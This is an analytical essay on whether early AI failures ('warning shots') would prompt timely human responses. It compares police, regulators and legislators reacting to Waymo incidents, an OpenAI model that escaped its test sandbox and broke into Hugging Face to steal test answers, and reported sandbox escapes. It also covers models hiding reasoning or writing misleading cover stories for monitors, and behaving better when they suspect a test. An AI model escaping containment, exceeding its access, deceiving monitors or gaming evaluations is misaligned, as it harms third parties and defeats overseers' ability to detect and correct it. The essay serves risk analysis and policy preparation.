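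Speed could matter even more. The Japanese police took 18 weeks to get from the soil result to the raid. In the earlier example of 200 two-week trials, each with a 2% chance of detection, an AI running ten at a time needs 40 weeks. If people needed 18 weeks to respond, they would still have an 89% chance of detecting it early enough to respond before it finished. An AI running 50 trials at a time would finish in eight weeks, so the same response would come too late even if someone recognised the first trial. Both cases assume that the AI doesn't notice the investigation. If it did, it could attack early, as the cult did.

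People might also be able to act much faster against an AI than the police did against the cult. A developer doesn't need a search warrant to suspend a model on its own computers, and nobody has to enter a building containing nerve gas. Copies that had escaped to computers in several countries would be harder to stop, because investigators would have to find them all and get several governments to cooperate. After the Tokyo attack, the police raided about 300 locations and arrested nearly 400 followers, but members still at large attempted further gas attacks in May.

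## What people have done about visible AI failures

The Japanese police needed months to work out what Aum Shinrikyo was making. Driverless cars are a much easier case, because the company running them is known and operates openly. Waymo tests and improves its cars on public roads under a California permit, so its record shows how fast people can respond to an AI's failures in nearly ideal conditions.

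### Driverless cars

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company's own analysis found that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

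Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the figures partly describe older versions of the cars. Figures for any AI that its developer replaces every few months also partly describe older versions.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without them. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Around the same time, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter mentions in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a clip of this went viral.

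On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May. Waymo must now show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

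The California DMV acted six days after Waymo's cars entered the construction closure, although the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It could move quickly because Waymo needed its permission to operate. The DMV had announced stronger enforcement rules in April, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). There was also a precedent in Cruise, another company, which had lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver, according to a California State Assembly paper.

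Cruise's case also shows how much regulators depend on a company's honesty. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human-driven car threw her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of not showing officials the video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

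The freeway ban supports the last three steps of the argument in the easiest kind of case. The failures were visible, officials understood them at once, and the response was quick. The ban also shows that visible failures can make learning take longer. Waymo has twice stopped carrying passengers on freeways and so lost much of its chance to practise, although it can still test outside California with specialists behind the wheel. A regulator can slow an AI's learning this way without suspecting any larger danger, as long as the AI is doing something that needs a permit.

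Correcting the problem took longer than the ban. Waymo changed its cars after May, but they were still driving into construction zones more than five months later. This is evidence for the first two steps, since a company with an excellent safety record and hundreds of millions of miles of experience still had more to learn from driving on real roads.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the model got out of its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. Nobody had told it to break into another company's computers, but it then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security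 incidents* (Mills, 2026) adds that hundreds of agents had coordinated their work on a message board.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and published an account of it on 16 July. It recognised without help that an AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agent used. The public learned the agent's source only when OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agent was its own. If an AI had escaped its developer's control and was running on rented computers, there might have been nobody to make such an announcement.

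Politicians responded quickly. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the American government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026). One of them, Republican Josh Hawley, sent the company 16 questions. He called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour had come to light, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). If he is right, somebody saw the failure and continued testing, much as officials at Kameido saw the mist and treated it as a nuisance.

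At the end of September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a court to bar its agents from other people's computers unless they had permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The next day, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley suggested that developers should pay for any damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that this competitive pressure will persist after a warning.

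OpenAI itself took the strongest action. By 26 September it had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This was more than nine weeks after it had admitted responsibility for the break-in, though a spokesperson said it had paused before.

Whether a warning is useful could depend on whether people take six days or nine weeks to respond. In the earlier example of an AI that runs 50 trials at a time and finishes all 200 in eight weeks, people who could respond in six days would have about a 95% chance of detecting a trial early enough, while people who needed nine weeks would always be too late.

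### What developers find in their own tests

The Hugging Face incident became public because it had a victim outside the company. Most misbehaviour happens where only the developer can see it. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In some, models escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites or tried to get around the software that monitors them. Many occurred in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most caused no known harm.

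Such numbers depend partly on how much testing companies do. According to Mills, Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

With so many incidents, failures are easy to find but hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of 30,000 incidents were part of a real attempt to gain power, and reviewers flagged 90% of those and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. They would flag about 309 incidents, only nine of them from a real attempt. Someone would have to investigate all 309 closely, probably while the models were still running. This weakens the fourth step of the argument, because one strange event may be easier to notice than thousands of slightly strange ones.

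Anthropic later tested its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the new Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The drop looks encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

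Visible failures can fall because a model behaves better or because it has got better at recognising when somebody is watching. For example, one model might break the rules 3.1% of the time everywhere, while another recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them but breaks the rules in 31% of the rest. Both would score 3.1% on the tests, but in real work the second might break the rules ten times as often.

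The comparison with Opus 5.5 gives some reason to think the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although it seems to have raised the possibility of a test less often. Anthropic could learn more by comparing the scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. If the rates were similar, concealment would be a less likely explanation. But a model can recognise a test without writing about it, and the AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

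How a developer removes a failure also matters. *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI companies with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which investigates every plane crash in enough detail to find its cause and has kept fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Such training could teach a model to wait for a better opportunity to misbehave as easily as it could teach honesty, as Cotra's story about Alex illustrates. Waymo's regulators could judge its correction by watching how the cars then drove, but they would have learned much less if the cars had behaved differently whenever an official was nearby.

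### Fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that by late November many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

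Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

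The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these fears are in companies with thousands of employees. But the report is good evidence that some insiders have recognised a danger before any disaster. So the fourth step of the argument may be easier for insiders than for the public. The fifth may be harder, because insiders who notice the problem often don't make the decisions, and their employer would lose money by stopping.

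Some staff at the companies and other researchers have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but fewer outsiders could notice a failure. Customers would no longer report odd behaviour, and independent researchers might have no access. An AI that worked mainly on its developer's own research could then gain a lot of experience while very few people observed it. Hugging Face's discovery shows that outside observers still matter even when a developer has not released a model.

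### Failures that people blame on AI

Four months after the Hugging Face incident, the opposite problem arose when some people suspected, without good evidence, that AI had caused a series of failures. On 12 November, a fault disrupted Microsoft's email and messaging services for almost 24 hours. The next day, the FAA grounded flights across the United States, for only the second time since the attacks of September 2001. On 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments and online banking.

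That evening the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that he believed AI was responsible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that Mullin's source was a technology industry contact he would not name. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated". The FAA, Microsoft and Chase did not blame AI. The FAA said a flood of data had destabilised old equipment, affecting 17 of its 22 control centres, and that it was still looking for the root cause. Microsoft blamed a software bug combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and Chase also blamed a software bug. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, shared Mullin's suspicion but doubted anybody had fully investigated the failures.

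The companies' explanations are more likely, because they are specific and because large computer systems failed in these ways long before AI could write software. But an AI attack could be hard to recognize. Microsoft said its bug had been in place since July, about four months before it caused an outage, and a flaw that an AI had planted as practice could look the same. Still, if investigators treated every outage as an AI attack, they would soon lose people's trust.

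### What a warning needs in order to work

Some AI governance researchers who want to halt progress towards superintelligence think people should not wait for a warning shot. They have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to bring about an effective response. The first is that it must be likely to happen. The table applies the other seven to the events of 2026.

| Condition | Hugging Face break-in | Waymo's freeway incidents | November outages |
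|---|---|---|---|
| Timely: people can still act | Apparently | Yes | Unclear |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Partly, since few people felt any effect | Partly, thanks to the viral clip | Yes |
| Sudden: it happens over a short time | Yes | Partly, since the problem went back to May | Yes, within five days |
| Unexpected: it changes people's beliefs | Partly | Hardly | Yes |
| Attributed: people believe that AI caused it | Yes, from Hugging Face's first report, though OpenAI's part emerged five days later | Yes, at once | Disputed |
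| Backlash: people turn against further AI development | Some | Only against driverless cars on freeways | Unclear |
| Response ready: a suitable policy is available | No, so politicians had to draft one | Yes, the permit | No |

These are rough judgments, and the conditions are not equally important. Waymo's incidents meet few of them well, yet they produced the fastest action because officials did not need public outrage to change a permit. A visceral and surprising event matters more when someone must first persuade a legislature that a danger exists.

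Older cyberattacks show that the impression an attack makes can differ from its technical importance. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which impressed security experts but few others. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. An AI's trial might similarly pass almost unnoticed if it was technically remarkable but caused little public disruption.

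The July break-in at Hugging Face was only partly unexpected. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*. But Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that experts' assessments and hacking benchmarks had led people to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Two months before the break-in, Claude Mythos Preview had turned 157 of 898 known software flaws into working attacks in a benchmark, and GPT-5.5 had managed 120. The break-in showed people who followed these results that a model might carry out such an attack without instructions, in order to pass a test.

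An event can meet the other conditions and still lead people to demand more AI. After a cyberattack, companies may decide they need more capable models to defend themselves. The day after OpenAI's announcement, for example, Willison wrote that unequal access to models was hurting people's ability to secure their software. That may well be true, but giving defenders better models would not necessarily slow the development of dangerous ones.

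### Whether to expect a useful warning

*Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025) is pessimistic about how people respond to smaller warning signs. It holds that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from weaker systems, and it describes humanity's reaction to those systems' lies and escape attempts as "a collective shrug". Each sign was easy to dismiss because the AI misbehaved only some of the time, in an artificial test, or perhaps while playing a role. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may never be a failure large enough to be obviously alarming.

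Within eleven weeks, the response to the Hugging Face incident included a bill, questions from both parties, a lawsuit, a Senate hearing and a pause in training. According to Mills, that incident and the ones that followed also led top AI executives to call for slower development and stronger regulation. Anthropic's head of alignment, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

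Yet some of the pessimism has proved justified. Some people at OpenAI considered the break-in a one-off, caused by an unusual test of an unreleased model. In November, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, so whatever effect the pause had, it had not prevented this gap. It is also unclear how much of the reaction was due to the break-in. Concern about AI had been growing for other reasons, and politicians may have used the incident to promote measures they already favoured.

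The site gives two precedents for how governments react to a shock. Even though COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory leak, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. If this is right, the response to a shock depends heavily on the plans people had already made.

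People who think useful warnings are fairly likely draw a similar practical conclusion. They expect clumsy early attempts from AIs that are about to be replaced or from overconfident ones like those in titotal's simulation. They see these early failures as an opportunity, since governments are usually better at reacting to harm than at preventing predicted harm. But a panicked government could react badly, for example by racing to build a more powerful AI of its own, so it is worth deciding on a response in advance.

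The contrast between Waymo and OpenAI is the best evidence for preparing. The DMV had a procedure before anything went wrong, while members of Congress had to start by writing a bill. For AI agents, preparation could include a requirement to report a break-in within a day or two, records that let a victim find out whose model attacked it, and an official with authority to suspend a model while experts investigate. These measures would also help with ordinary accidents, so people could support them without agreeing about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

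Preparing to use a warning for political purposes is risky, because people who badly want a warning may exaggerate weak evidence. A false alarm could then make the next real failure easier to dismiss. Preparation also doesn't help with a system that fails only in ways nobody sees. *Will there be warning shots?* recommends acting now for that reason, while accepting that people should also be ready to use any warning that comes. The two sides disagree more about whether it is safe to wait than about whether to prepare.

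### The proposals of late 2026

The international response in late 2026 consisted mostly of promises. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

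The shared alerts could be useful for the fourth step of the argument. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by an unknown AI, which turned out to be OpenAI's. Alerts might bring such evidence together in hours instead of days, and might reveal that several small incidents at different companies followed the same pattern. But companies would have to report their own embarrassing failures, and the Paris Call does little to make them do so. It also gives nobody the kind of authority the DMV used against Waymo.

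OpenAI's proposal is aimed at the fifth step. At the end of November, its leaders suggested that AI companies agree on gradually rising limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. This would allow people to act before an AI failed, without waiting for a warning shot. The proposal would measure ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction.

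Perplexity is disputed as a measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The limit could then backfire, because Mills identifies reinforcement learning as one cause of the control problem. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safeguards, as OpenAI's model did when it looked for the answers to its test.
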